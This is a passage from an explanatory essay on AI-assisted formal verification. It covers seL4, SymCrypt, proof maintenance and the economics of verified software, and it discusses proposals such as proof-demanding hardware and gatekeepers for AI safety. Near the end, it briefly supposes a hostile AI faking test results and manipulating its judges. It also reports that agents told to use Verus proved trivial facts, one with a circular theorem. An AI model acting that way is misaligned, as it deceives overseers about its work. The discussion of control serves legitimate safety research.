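Only authenticated commands were allowed to reach the flight computer. After step 3, every message to that computer had to pass through the encryption component, and seL4 prevented any other part of the system from bypassing it. Enforcing the rule therefore depended on seL4, its configuration and that one small component, not on Linux being free of bugs. The attackers who controlled Linux could send false camera data, but the mission software checked what it received. Another verified component, added in phase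 3, kept the helicopter inside a permitted area even if other software failed.

Fisher and colleagues, who managed the programme, report that the safety pilot noticed no difference in handling. The attacks were a good test of security because the attackers knew the design and had far more access than an outsider would. But nobody proved that the whole aircraft was secure. The networking component was ordinary C, the final argument was informal, and the tests excluded radio jamming and attacks on the hardware. The quadcopter also withstood attacks at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2021, according to Gernot (2021) on the seL4 mailing list.

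Later projects follow the same path. In DARPA's PROVERS programme, Collins Aerospace (2025) ran unmodified software for coordinating several drones in a virtual machine on seL4. The software completed a simulated surveillance mission on real computing hardware. As in the first stage of the helicopter's conversion, the drone software is as likely to contain bugs as before, but seL4 controls everything that enters or leaves it.

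### SymCrypt: replacing one algorithm at a time

Microsoft's SymCrypt library supplies cryptography to Windows and Azure. Its engineers write new versions of algorithms in Rust, and a separate group proves them correct in Lean using Aeneas. Microsoft Research reports complete proofs for two algorithms already running in Windows Insider builds, which volunteers test before general release. One is SHA-3, which computes checksums that are hard to forge. The other is ML-KEM, which establishes secret keys and should resist quantum computers. AES-GCM, FrodoKEM and ML-DSA are among the next algorithms to be verified.

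Speed was a requirement from the start. A central step of ML-KEM, called NTT, transforms a polynomial stored as 256 numbers. The Rust function has one version for Intel and AMD processors with certain fast instructions, another for Arm, and a portable one. For every array *a* that represents a valid polynomial, the theorem states that

poly(ntt(*a*)) = NTT(poly(*a*)),

where "poly" gives the polynomial that an array represents, and NTT on the right is the transformation in the published standard. The tools translate the code for each type of processor and combine the results, so one theorem covers all three versions. Reviewers still have to trust short Lean descriptions of some of the special instructions.

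The engineers don't have to read Lean. For each function, a web page shows what the theorem assumes and guarantees, so a cryptographer can spot a wrong assumption or a guarantee that is too weak.

Most replacements will be harder than replacing SymCrypt's ML-KEM code. The ML-KEM standard defines the correct output, the developers can test their Lean version of the standard against official examples, and applications receive the new code in an ordinary update. ML-KEM is also so new that few programs can depend on an old version's quirks. SymCrypt is still the closest of these cases to routine replacement, because product engineers own the code and can keep changing it while others maintain the proofs.

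### When a small change breaks a proof

A correct change to a program can invalidate its proof. Suppose a function returns the last digit of *n*:

lastDigit(*n*) = *n* mod 10.

A proof might start by replacing lastDigit with its definition and then simplify the result. Suppose a programmer then moves the calculation into a helper function, so that lastDigit(*n*) = helper(*n*) and helper(*n*) = *n* mod 10. The program behaves as before, but the proof fails at helper(*n*) because nothing tells Lean to replace helper with its definition.

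Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, measured how often proofs break when a program is refactored. They made 458 altered versions of programs from the VERINA benchmark, each with a Lean proof that it behaves like the original. They rechecked the original programs' proofs, unchanged, against the altered versions.

| Change to the program | Human-written proofs that survived | Proofs by three AI provers that survived |
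|---|---|---|
| Give the whole calculation a temporary name | 100% | 100% |
| Move code into a helper function | 4.3% | 13.3–26.8% |
| Swap operands or reverse a condition | 44.2% | 67.6–72.4% |

On tasks that had both an AI proof and a human-written reference proof, the AI proofs survived changes more often, by 16 to 20 percentage points overall. Those tasks were few and short, and the reference proofs were not written to be robust.

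The low survival rates make the proofs look more fragile than they are. Where code had moved into a helper, adding the helper's name at one point in the proof repaired 109 of the 139 failures that the researchers tried to fix this way. They note that they didn't measure maintenance effort, and their programs are tiny. A new algorithm or data structure can invalidate the argument behind a proof, and then someone has to find a new argument.

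Proofs can also fail when the program stays the same. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes code for moving data safely in memory, which Ochem had proved correct seven years earlier in SPARK, a version of the language Ada with a solver. A newer solver searches for proofs differently and could not complete this one. Ochem expected the repair to take several days and kept putting it off. In 2026 an AI agent repaired the proof in about an hour, with a few hints, and then reworked it so that the solver needed less time. Ochem is product chief at AdaCore, which sells the SPARK tools. This is also a single case, and a favourable one, because the code already contained notes on why it was correct.

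When a proof fails after an edit, developers can't tell at first whether the edit was harmless or introduced a bug. Microsoft's team reruns its proofs as the Rust code changes and investigates each failure. If an agent can't repair the proof, someone still has to work out whether the program is wrong.

### What a proof about one part is worth

All the verified replacements here are partial. Fisher and colleagues recommend this, since many systems have a small part on which security depends and a much larger part that matters less. They suggest starting with components that protect or support many others, such as operating system kernels, compilers and cryptography. They also advised against verifying existing code, because experts had to work out from the code what it was supposed to do. The proofs for libsignal and the fuzz-tested libraries suggest that AI has weakened this case against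 verifying existing code.

The value of a partial proof depends on the rest of the system. Let *A* be everything the proof assumes about a component's inputs and memory, and let *G* be what the component guarantees. The theorem is

*A* ⇒ *G*.

Unverified code around a verified component can make *A* false. The theorem about the multiplication function in curve25519-dalek requires every part of an input number to be below 2⁵⁴, so it would no longer apply if unverified code passed in a number with a larger part. Unverified code can also read or overwrite the component's memory. If a faulty image decoder shares memory with a cryptographic library, an attacker may be able to use the decoder to read or change the secret keys, and no proof about the library prevents this.

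In the helicopter, seL4 protected each component's memory and the mission software checked incoming data, so the important assumptions held even when an attacker controlled Linux. SymCrypt's proofs rule out wrong results from the verified functions, but they don't provide such isolation to programs that use the library, so an attacker can still exploit a bug elsewhere in the same program. If a verified component used to contain 5% of a product's exploitable bugs, an attacker can still use any of the other 95%.

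Two verified components don't automatically form a verified pair either. If the first supplies the second, someone must prove that

*G*₁ ⇒ *A*₂,

and both statements have to be in the same formal language. Galois describes today's verified systems as "islands of trust", because researchers have built dozens of incompatible formal descriptions of C, of memory, of concurrency and of the intermediate languages that compilers use. AI can help to write the missing links, but people have to agree on what the statements at each boundary mean.

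## What verified replacement costs and who would pay

Proofs cost money, and so does connecting verified components, so whoever pays must expect a return. In his December 2025 prediction, Kleppmann argues that verified software is rare because, for most systems, the bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them. He expects AI to change this by making proofs cheaper and by writing a great deal of new code that people must either review or trust. He would rather have the AI prove that code correct. He therefore expects verification to become common, and suspects that the last obstacle will be cultural, because engineers will have to realise that it has become practical.

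### When verification pays

AI lowers some of the costs of verification much more than others, so it helps to separate them. Let *L* be the loss that verification would prevent over the life of a program, counting everyone the bugs would hurt, and let *q* be the share of that loss that the program's owner bears. Verified replacement pays for the owner if

*q* · *L* > specification + proof + migration + maintenance.

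Migration is the switching cost *S*. Maintenance is the extra work of keeping the proof valid as the program changes. The owner can add other savings, such as less code review, to the left side. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay on the obstacles to verified software, reports that proofs also gave engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) the confidence to try optimisations they would otherwise have considered too risky.

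Two calculations show how the right side behaves. Both are arithmetic on assumed figures, not reported costs. The first puts a price on seL4's 20 person-years of proof for 8,700 lines of C, at an assumed $200,000 per person-year:

20 × $200,000 / 8,700 ≈ $460 per line.

The team's own figure of $362 per line, which also covers writing the kernel, implies a cheaper person-year. At $460 per line, verified code would have to prevent at least that much in losses per line to justify its cost, not counting migration or maintenance. Few programs outside aircraft, weapons and banking could do that.

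The second calculation assumes that the proof makes up 60% of a project's cost and becomes 100 times cheaper, while everything else costs the same as before. The whole project then becomes cheaper by a factor of

1 / (0.40 + 0.60/100) = 1/0.406 ≈ 2.5.

Making proofs free would barely raise this factor, to 2.5, because the other 40% of the cost would remain. If AI halved the other costs as well as making proofs cheaper, the factor would rise to about 4.9. These results depend heavily on proof's 60% share of the cost. Proofs and proof tools took almost 90% of the work on seL4, which would give a factor of nearly 8, but that total doesn't include migration.

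The cost of migration can decide whether verified software replaces unverified software. Researchers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified implementation of the protocol that secures web connections. Few programs use it, while OpenSSL, which has no such proof, is widely used. One reason is that miTLS offers different functions from OpenSSL, so developers would have to rewrite their applications to switch.

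### How cost grows with size

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* applies the seL4 team's experience, that effort grows with the square of a program's size, to other software. Taking seL4 as 10,000 lines, a program of *n* lines would need

20 · (*n* / 10,000)²

person-years of proof by hand. The essay lists several widely used programs as candidates. The table applies the formula to three of them, again at $200,000 per person-year:

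| Program | Lines | Proof by hand | 10 times faster with AI | 100 times faster with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zlib (compression) | 55,000 | $121 million | $12 million | $1.2 million |
| libcurl (data transfer) | 149,000 | $890 million | $89 million | $8.9 million |
| SQLite (database) | 156,000 | $970 million | $97 million | $9.7 million |

Under this rule, a 100-fold speed-up lets the same team verify a program only ten times as large. Even with that speed-up, verifying Linux, which has about 40 million lines, would take 3.2 million person-years.

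These estimates are probably too high. The 20 person-years include time spent building tools that now exist, and the rule comes from an operating system kernel, whose parts are unusually interdependent. A library of mostly independent functions should scale better. According to the essay, speed-ups of 3 to 10 times are most plausible for the next few years. That fits the estimates for the Move borrow checker, where an expert guided the agent throughout. CryptoProver was far faster on curve25519-dalek, but people had already supplied the contracts.

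### Who bears the loss

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders a negative externality, and Kleppmann suggests that software bugs are one. Suppose a program's bugs will cost $10 million over its life, and a verified replacement costs $2 million in all. Replacing it would leave society $8 million better off. But if users bear 90% of the loss, the owner would save only $1 million by spending $2 million, so the old program stays. The owner's share would have to be at least

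$2 million / $10 million = 20%.

If the proof is 60% of the cost and becomes 100 times cheaper, the replacement costs $812,000, and the share of losses the owner must bear to justify it falls to about 8%. An owner who bears 10% would now go ahead. Cheaper proof can therefore persuade an owner to replace the software, as greater liability can.

Verified open-source software also has a free-rider problem. If 1,000 companies would each save $10,000 from a verified zlib, they would save $10 million together, but none would pay $2 million for it alone, and each can wait for another to do so. The volunteers who maintain the code would do much of the work and receive almost none of the benefit. AI reduces the cost but does not remove this problem.

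The owner's share is larger for a company that runs its own software. Category Labs (2026), a blockchain developer, proved in Rocq that any transaction its system accepts can pay at least its fees when it runs. If a sender's balance were too small, the system would stop processing the whole block, so the company had a direct interest in ruling this out. The proof took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025. Category Labs guesses that AI agents could now do over 95% of it, which would cut the work to less than one person-week.

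### Liability, procurement and the Cyber Resilience Act

Most software licences exclude the maker's liability as far as the law allows, which keeps *q* low. Two European laws adopted in 2024 could raise it. One of them, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers most software and connected devices sold commercially in the EU. Under the text as adopted, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, when the main duties apply, they must also deliver products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and handle new ones during a support period, normally at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

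The act doesn't require proofs, and a manufacturer can comply by testing and patching. But the word "known" covers more vulnerabilities when AI can find them by the thousand, and the manufacturer has to fix each one. The act doesn't cover volunteers who publish code without a commercial purpose. A company that builds their code into a product is responsible for that product, so it has a reason to help pay for verified components.

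The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost private data without proving that the manufacturer was careless. In many cases a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. AI that discovers such defects cheaply would weaken this defence. The directive doesn't cover a business's lost profits, so victims would still bear much of the loss from a cyberattack.

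Procurement rules work differently because the buyer pays for assurance. DARPA did this when it funded verified software for military aircraft. A government could demand a machine-checked proof for a few components, such as cryptography, in everything it buys. Suppliers would then share the cost of one verified library instead of each waiting for the others to pay for it. The contract would have to name the property to be proved, because a supplier could otherwise meet a demand for "formally verified" software with a proof of something trivial.

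### 23,019 potential flaws

AI also raises *L*, because attackers can use it to find bugs. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had given only to selected organisations, flagged 23,019 potential vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587 as real and 1,094 as high or critical.

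The total is uncertain. In Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), the security company Echo warns that the checked findings were probably not a random sample, so the others may be less accurate. Mythos rated eight of the 27 published flaws with official identifiers as critical, but only one kept that rating. Mythos had not taken into account that an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential to exploit the flaw in Temporal Server, which the maintainers scored 2.3 out of 10. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), Schneier finds the data suspicious and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. Elektroniktidningen's *Enklare AI-verktyg hittar samma buggar som Mythos* ("Simpler AI tools find the same bugs as Mythos") reports that the maintainers of curl accepted only one of five findings that the model had called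 confirmed. Few bugs may have been left to find, because earlier AI tools had already helped to remove two or three hundred from curl.

Even on a cautious reading, people could not fix bugs as fast as AI found them. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly. Timing explains part of the gap, since maintainers normally get 90 days before publication. But on 2 November, Anthropic (2026) counted only 629 known patches for 5,087 vulnerabilities of all severities, or about 12%. The company may have missed patches that maintainers did not announce.

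Owners fix their own code much faster than open-source projects do. In three weeks, companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to ownership, since companies can patch their own code while open-source fixes have to go through volunteers. Birchtree's *AI thinks different* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is what we would expect if owners do more of this work when they bear more of the loss.

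The flood of newly found bugs makes verified replacement more valuable but harder to adopt. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic spent less than $2,000 and under a day turning a known Linux kernel flaw into a working attack that gives full control of a computer. When attacks are this cheap, an unpatched bug costs more, and a proof that rules out a class of bugs makes many separate patches unnecessary. But maintainers who are too busy to review a two-line fix won't have time to review a new library. Verification helps them most when it also proves that a patch changes nothing else, because they then have less to review.

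### Cheaper ways to reduce the loss

Proof is worth paying for only if it saves more than it costs, counting only the losses that cheaper methods would not prevent. *No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) divides bugs into violations of universal rules, such as memory safety, and violations of rules specific to one program, such as "every voter can only vote once". A memory-safe language like Rust prevents most bugs of the first kind in every program its compiler accepts, without anyone having to write a specification.

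According to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, memory errors account for 70% of security vulnerabilities. The share must be much lower for programs in Java or Python, which already prevent most such errors. For a C program, assume that a rewrite in Rust would remove 70% of the $10 million loss in the earlier example. A proof could then prevent at most $3 million. Even at the reduced cost of $812,000, the owner would have to bear

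$812,000 / $3 million ≈ 27%

of the loss, instead of 8%, to justify the proof. AI makes the rewrite cheap too. Bun's port to Rust cost about 31 cents per line at list prices, although its `unsafe` blocks still depend on programmers being careful.

Another inexpensive method is to make less code reachable. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes how Claude searched 25 projects for code that outsiders could reach unnecessarily. In OpenSSH, which people use to log in to remote computers, data from outsiders could reach 4,500 lines of code for an experimental feature before the program checked whether that feature was on. After a fix, outsiders could no longer reach about 20% of the code. Like a proof, this protects against bugs that nobody has found yet, but only in the code it closes off.

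Fuzzing and AI code review look for bugs one at a time. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two systems that Google runs on V8, the part of Chrome that executes JavaScript: Fuzzilli, a fuzzer made for JavaScript engines, and BigSleep, which uses a language model to review new code. From April to September 2026, BigSleep filed 441 reports and Fuzzilli 316. After Groß removed duplicates, reports that led to no fix, and bugs that weren't vulnerabilities, 45 remained for BigSleep and 37 for Fuzzilli. Only 25% of the bugs overlapped, though the potential overlap in separate experiments was about 60%. Groß recommends using both systems. He could not compare their cost per bug because nobody had tuned either one for cost.

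### The comparison on 21 logic bugs

In December 2026, Anthropic published its comparison of four methods for finding logic bugs, which rarely cause a crash. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, the researchers used 21 bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026: nine from the database SQLite, eight from the image library image-png, and four from the compression programs zstd and Brotli. Claude Mythos 5 received the source code from before each fix and had three runs per bug, with up to 1,000 test inputs per run. A bug counted as found if at least one input gave different results in the old and corrected versions.

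In the blind trials, the model had to work out which rule the program might break. In the informed trials, the researchers gave it the rule.

| Method | Blind | Informed |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review: the model reads the code and tests its suspicions | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proof: the model argues that the code is right, without a proof checker | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
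| Fuzzing with help from the model | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |
| Symbolic execution, which searches for inputs by logic instead of trial | 0 of 21 | 2 of 21 confirmed |

In the informed trials of symbolic execution, the model found 13 bugs by reading the code, but the search engine confirmed only two of them.

Memory explains some of the models' success. When asked about the bugs without being shown any code, Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the ten disclosed by the end of 2024. Nine of the 21 bugs were not recalled by any model. In blind code review, Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15 bugs, including five of those nine, while Claude Opus 4.5 found five, including one of the nine. The improvement between models is therefore real, though the sample is tiny. When applied to current software, the same method found a flaw in macOS that could give a local user full control.

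The comparison included no machine-checked proofs, so it can't show whether they would have done better. It does show that a specification is useful even without such a proof. Giving the model the rule that the program broke nearly doubled the success rate of code review and raised the number of bugs found by informal proofs from 8 to 21. These gains overstate the benefit of a real specification, because the researchers supplied exactly the relevant rule, while someone writing a specification has to write down many rules without knowing which one will matter. Even so, a team that has paid for a specification can get a good part of its value from inexpensive review, and can decide later whether to pay for a proof.

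Fuzzers can also benefit from written rules. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes a system in which an agent writes rules into the program as assertions, and the fuzzer gets credit for coming close to breaking one. On two benchmarks, the system found 34% to 370% more bugs than leading agent-based systems. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) have an agent infer rules from Python code and its documentation, then test them on many generated inputs. Such tests can miss a violation, so they probably aren't enough for the library that protects everybody's messages, though they may be enough for a company deciding how much to spend on an ordinary program.

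Cheap proofs can also be worthless. In an experiment from September 2026, the blogger Luu asked agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to write the zstd compression format in Rust. Some instructions named a technique, such as fuzzing, Lean or Verus, and others named none. Luu ran each version 80 times at each of two levels of effort. At the higher level, fuzzing and tests of general properties did slightly better on average than formal methods, and agents with no extra instructions also did well. The agents told to use Verus mostly proved simple facts about array positions, and one of their theorems assumed its own conclusion. Many agents forgot to reverse the order of a stream of bits and missed the mistake because their test data read the same in both directions. The experiment covers one main task and agents without expert guidance, so it is weak evidence of what proof can achieve. But a customer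 who pays only for "some formal verification" may well get proofs like these.

### Who is paying now

Investors are paying for the tools. The Indian Express's *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026) reports that Axiom, a year-old company with about 20 employees, raised $200 million in March 2026 at a valuation of $1.6 billion. Its rival Harmonic was valued at $1.45 billion in a funding round the previous autumn. Both began with systems that prove mathematical theorems in Lean and now want to check code, especially if AI wrote it. Stanford professor Clark Barrett co-founded another new company, &Truth, which the article says hopes to verify in hours or days what takes experts years.

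A high valuation reflects what investors expect, but it doesn't show that customers will buy proofs. Bogdan Vasilescu of Carnegie Mellon University, quoted by The Indian Express, points out that people can't always specify what it means for a program to be correct. AWS's Project C2 requires much less from the customer. It uses automated reasoning to look for bugs, given a link to the code and a sentence or two about what to look for. AWS claims to have found about 800 bugs in 22 open-source projects, according to iTnews' *AWS unveils new software bug finder*. Customers may find it easier to justify paying for a list of bugs than for evidence that their code has none.

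The money for verifying particular programs comes from a small group:

| Payer | Software | Why it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | SymCrypt | Uses it in Windows and Azure |
| Category Labs | Its own blockchain | A failure can stop the system |
| DARPA | Military aircraft and drones | Public defence research |
| Beneficial AI Foundation | Signal's messaging software, through Signal Shot | Philanthropy |
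| Google DeepMind and Anthropic | libsignal; 123 open-source libraries | Research that also demonstrates their models |

The first two payers own the software and bear much of the loss. The others pay for benefits that go largely to other people, so their support depends on budgets and interests that can change. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* advises funders to choose widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines and to have a concrete plan for getting the verified code adopted. Funders would also have to plan for maintenance after adoption, because a grant that covers only the first proof leaves volunteer maintainers to repair it every time the program changes.

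## Proposals for AI systems with proven safety limits

Language models and learned controllers are also unverified components, and they are far less predictable than ordinary programs because they acquire their behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Since 2023, several researchers have proposed using proofs to limit what such systems can do. Their idea resembles the verified guard, in which a small proved component checks the results of an unproved one. A guard for a binary search only has to compare a few elements of an array, but a proof about an AI system that controls a power grid has to cover events outside the computer, such as blackouts.

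### Hardware that demands proofs

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) considers AI systems that are more capable than people and possibly hostile. Companies train their models to behave well, but anyone can retrain a model once its weights are public, and determined users can get round the training. The paper therefore proposes building the limits into the equipment that an AI system needs to act. Computers, drones and laboratory machines would carry out an instruction only if it came with a proof that it obeys an agreed rule.

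The plan relies on a sound checker, which accepts only valid proofs, however intelligent the prover is. Such a checker can be tiny, and one for the proof language Metamath has 300 lines of Python. AI may write the programs and their proofs, but not the checker, and people keep control of the specifications.

The proposal has four building blocks:

- *Proof-carrying code* is a program that comes with a proof that it meets a specification. George Necula proposed it in the 1990s for simpler properties.
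- *Provably compliant hardware* can physically do only what its specification allows. A graphics processor of this kind would run nothing but proof-carrying code.
- A *provable contract* is a rule that secure hardware checks before each action, for example that a drone has permission to fly.
- A *provable meta-contract* controls how people may change the other contracts, for example by a vote.

A terrorist group that wanted to use AI to make and spread a virus would need a program to design it, a data centre to run the program, a machine to make the DNA and drones to release the virus. Each would require its own proof of safety, so the group would have to get past all four checks.

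Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most powerful programs on such hardware will not be neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify easily. A network would discover an algorithm, and other tools would extract it and rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof. Tegmark described what he called a toy example in a talk, *Provably Safe AI*. An automated tool analyzed a network that had learned to add numbers and wrote a Python program that does the same. The researchers then proved in Dafny that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones absent from the training data.

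The paper's subtitle calls this approach the only path to controllable AGI, meaning AI with general abilities like a person's. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every structure satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Tegmark and Omohundro reason from this that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a capable enough AI may find it. This goes too far, because the theorem guarantees only that some system fitting the axioms violates the property, and the axioms may describe the real system too loosely to rule out other systems. Failing to find a proof also doesn't show that none exists. Their other argument is stronger. An adversary can fake test results and manipulate the people who judge them, but can't fake a proof unless the proof checker has a bug, like the one behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

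The plan also needs every maker of powerful hardware to take part, since an attacker could otherwise use a machine that runs code without requiring a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro compare the necessary rules to drug approval, except that the hardware would enforce them automatically. They acknowledge that some of the technology doesn't exist yet. The first tasks they suggest are more modest, such as building a computer that nobody can log in to without valid credentials. These tasks are much like the software projects that AI systems carried out in 2026.

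### World model, specification and verifier

Before a drone can check a proof of safety, someone has to define what safety means for it and describe the air, buildings and people around it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out what such a proof requires. Its 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts.

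The *world model* describes how the environment responds to the AI system. Given a state of the world and an action, it returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the system then observes. It returns a set because some uncertainties have no reliable probabilities. An engineer may know from records that a generator fails about once in 10,000 hours, but may know only the range of ways people could react to a new electricity price. The guarantee therefore has to hold for every distribution in the set. The world model has the same role as the machine model in a proof about a program, but has to cover far more than a processor.

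The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. It assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of an AI system and a world model, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt. The *verifier* calculates that number or proves a limit on it, without anyone having to understand how the AI system works inside. The system passes if the result lies in a permitted range.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

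| Part | Level 0 | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None; the training data contain hidden assumptions | 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | None | 3: handwritten rules for limited properties | 7: everything that people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | 4: automated tests that adapt to the system's responses | 10: a proof short enough for people to read |

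They consider a verifier strong enough at level 8 or above. At level 8, testing has a known limit on what it has not yet covered, and at level 9 the verifier proves a limit on the probability of failure. On this scale, the millions of lines of Lean about libsignal count as level 9, because a machine can check them but no person will read them.

One of the paper's eight examples is the verified rewrite of old code, under another name. An AI system would infer what the old program was meant to do, agree the specification with the people concerned, and write a new version with a proof. The "world" in this example is mostly a computer, which engineers designed to follow exact rules. Other examples include household robots, medical diagnosis and climate stabilisation, where nobody has exact rules to start from.

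### One power-grid decision

A *gatekeeper* applies these parts to an AI system at work, and lets its output take effect only with a checked guarantee. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposed this in the founding document of a programme at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Let *M* be the set of world models that experts consider possible, *a* the proposed action, and δ the highest acceptable risk. The gatekeeper needs a proof that

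Pₘ(harm if the system does *a*) ≤ δ for every model *m* in *M*.

One application Dalrymple suggests is power dispatch, the choice of which power stations run and how much they produce. In an example with invented numbers, an AI system plans the next hour for a region that will need at most 900 megawatts (MW). It proposes to use three gas units of 200 MW each, wind farms that should supply 300 MW, and a battery that can supply 150 MW for the whole hour. Harm means that supply falls below demand. The limit δ on the probability of harm is one in a million per hour, which keeps the risk over a year below 1%.

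According to the world model, each gas unit fails during the hour with probability 1 in 10,000, and the wind farms lose more than half their output with probability 2 in 10,000. The plan provides 1,050 MW, which leaves 150 MW to spare. When demand is at its highest, the loss of one gas unit or of more than 150 MW of wind would cause a blackout. The risk is about

3/10,000 + 2/10,000 = 5/10,000,

or 500 times the limit, so the gatekeeper rejects the plan.

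The AI system tries again with a fourth gas unit, which raises the spare supply to 350 MW. The region can now lose any one unit, or all of its wind power. A blackout requires two failed units, or one failed unit together with a loss of more than 150 MW of wind. Four units form six pairs, so if failures are independent, the risk is at most

6 · (1/10,000)² + 4 · (1/10,000) · (2/10,000) = 1.4/10,000,000.

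This is below the limit. The AI system supplies a proof, the checker accepts it, and the plan takes effect.

The result depends on the failures being independent. A storm can shut down wind farms and damage a gas plant at the same time. If the experts can't rule this out, *M* should include models in which the failures coincide. In the worst of these, a gas unit fails whenever the wind power drops, so the risk is at least 2 in 10,000 and the gatekeeper rejects the same plan. A proof that assumes independence is still mathematically valid if the assumption is false, but it no longer guarantees the region's safety.

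Dalrymple includes a backup controller because a region still needs electricity while the AI system looks for a better plan. The backup performs less well than the main controller but meets the specification in a wider range of conditions, and it takes over when the main controller fails verification. While the grid runs, a monitor compares measurements with the world model so that operators can spot conditions that the proof didn't allow for.

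Dalrymple's example of a specification limits the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. A simple limit on blackouts would hold the AI responsible even for those that a storm would have caused anyway. But to use Dalrymple's specification, someone has to define "doing nothing" for a grid that constantly needs new instructions.

In Dalrymple's plan, AI would do much of the work. General models would help experts write the world model and the specification. They would also search for proofs and serve as the starting point for a controller that is easy to verify. For a neural network, the proof may rest on a certificate, which is hard to find but easy to check.

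### What a world model leaves out

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that formal verification won't provide strong guarantees against the most serious AI dangers in the near term. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, and people have exact rules for programs but not for the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to verify its software, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

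Biology is much harder to model than a spacecraft. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effect on a human body over years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, with two billion atoms. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. The starting data for such a simulation are also missing. Scientists at Google spent years mapping one millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, comparing what the proposals require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

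A commenter on Dickson's post objects that the proposals often require less than Dickson assumes. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and a machine can meet that requirement by checking each order against a list, without simulating bodies. This answers Dickson's objection well for known pathogens, but a list can't include a virus that nobody has described. The same paper proposes a system that would keep the risk of harmful applications of any given sequence below a set limit, and Dickson's objection applies fully to that system.

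Omohundro replied to Dickson in the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He agreed with most of the specific points but concluded that engineers don't have to verify existing systems, because they can design new ones to be provably safe. He added that physicists know the laws that govern everyday life, and that each branch of engineering has its own models and rules for safe design. Another participant answered that these models are approximations, each suited to one kind of problem, and that engineers leave large margins for effects they can't model.

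Proofs can allow for large safety margins. The grid plan covers any demand up to 900 MW, so nobody has to predict the exact figure. Margins help less when nobody knows how large they should be, as with an unfamiliar virus.

Even computers can be too varied to model. One participant in the discussion imagines a program that sends a series of ordinary requests to a database server on the internet that trigger an unknown bug. Proving that the program never does this would require a model of every system it might contact. It is therefore much easier to prove that a program resists attacks than to prove that it never harms anything else. This favours Omohundro's main goal, which is to protect infrastructure from AI attacks, over a general guarantee about what an AI system will do.

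Future discoveries in physics are a smaller problem. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who worries that such discoveries may make a safety proof irrelevant. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that current theories are accurate in the conditions where today's AI systems operate, and that a specification can require a system to stay within those conditions. It is harder to dismiss Goertzel's suspicion that a safety proof is possible only for a fictitious AI that would need an infeasible amount of computing power.

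### How Dalrymple and colleagues defend world models

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model, and gave three replies. They say that a guarantee can take the model's own unreliability into account. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each of *n* steps. If a system provably meets its specification within the model, it meets it in the real world with probability at least

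(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Take an invented ε of 1 in 10,000 per hour. Over a year of 8,760 hours, this gives

0.9999^8760 ≈ 0.42.

Even if harm were impossible within the model, the guaranteed chance of a safe year in the real world would be only 42%. The true chance could be much higher, since an error in the model need not cause harm, but nobody would have proved it. To justify a limit of one in a million per hour, experts would need evidence that the model fails about that rarely, and that evidence is hard to collect.

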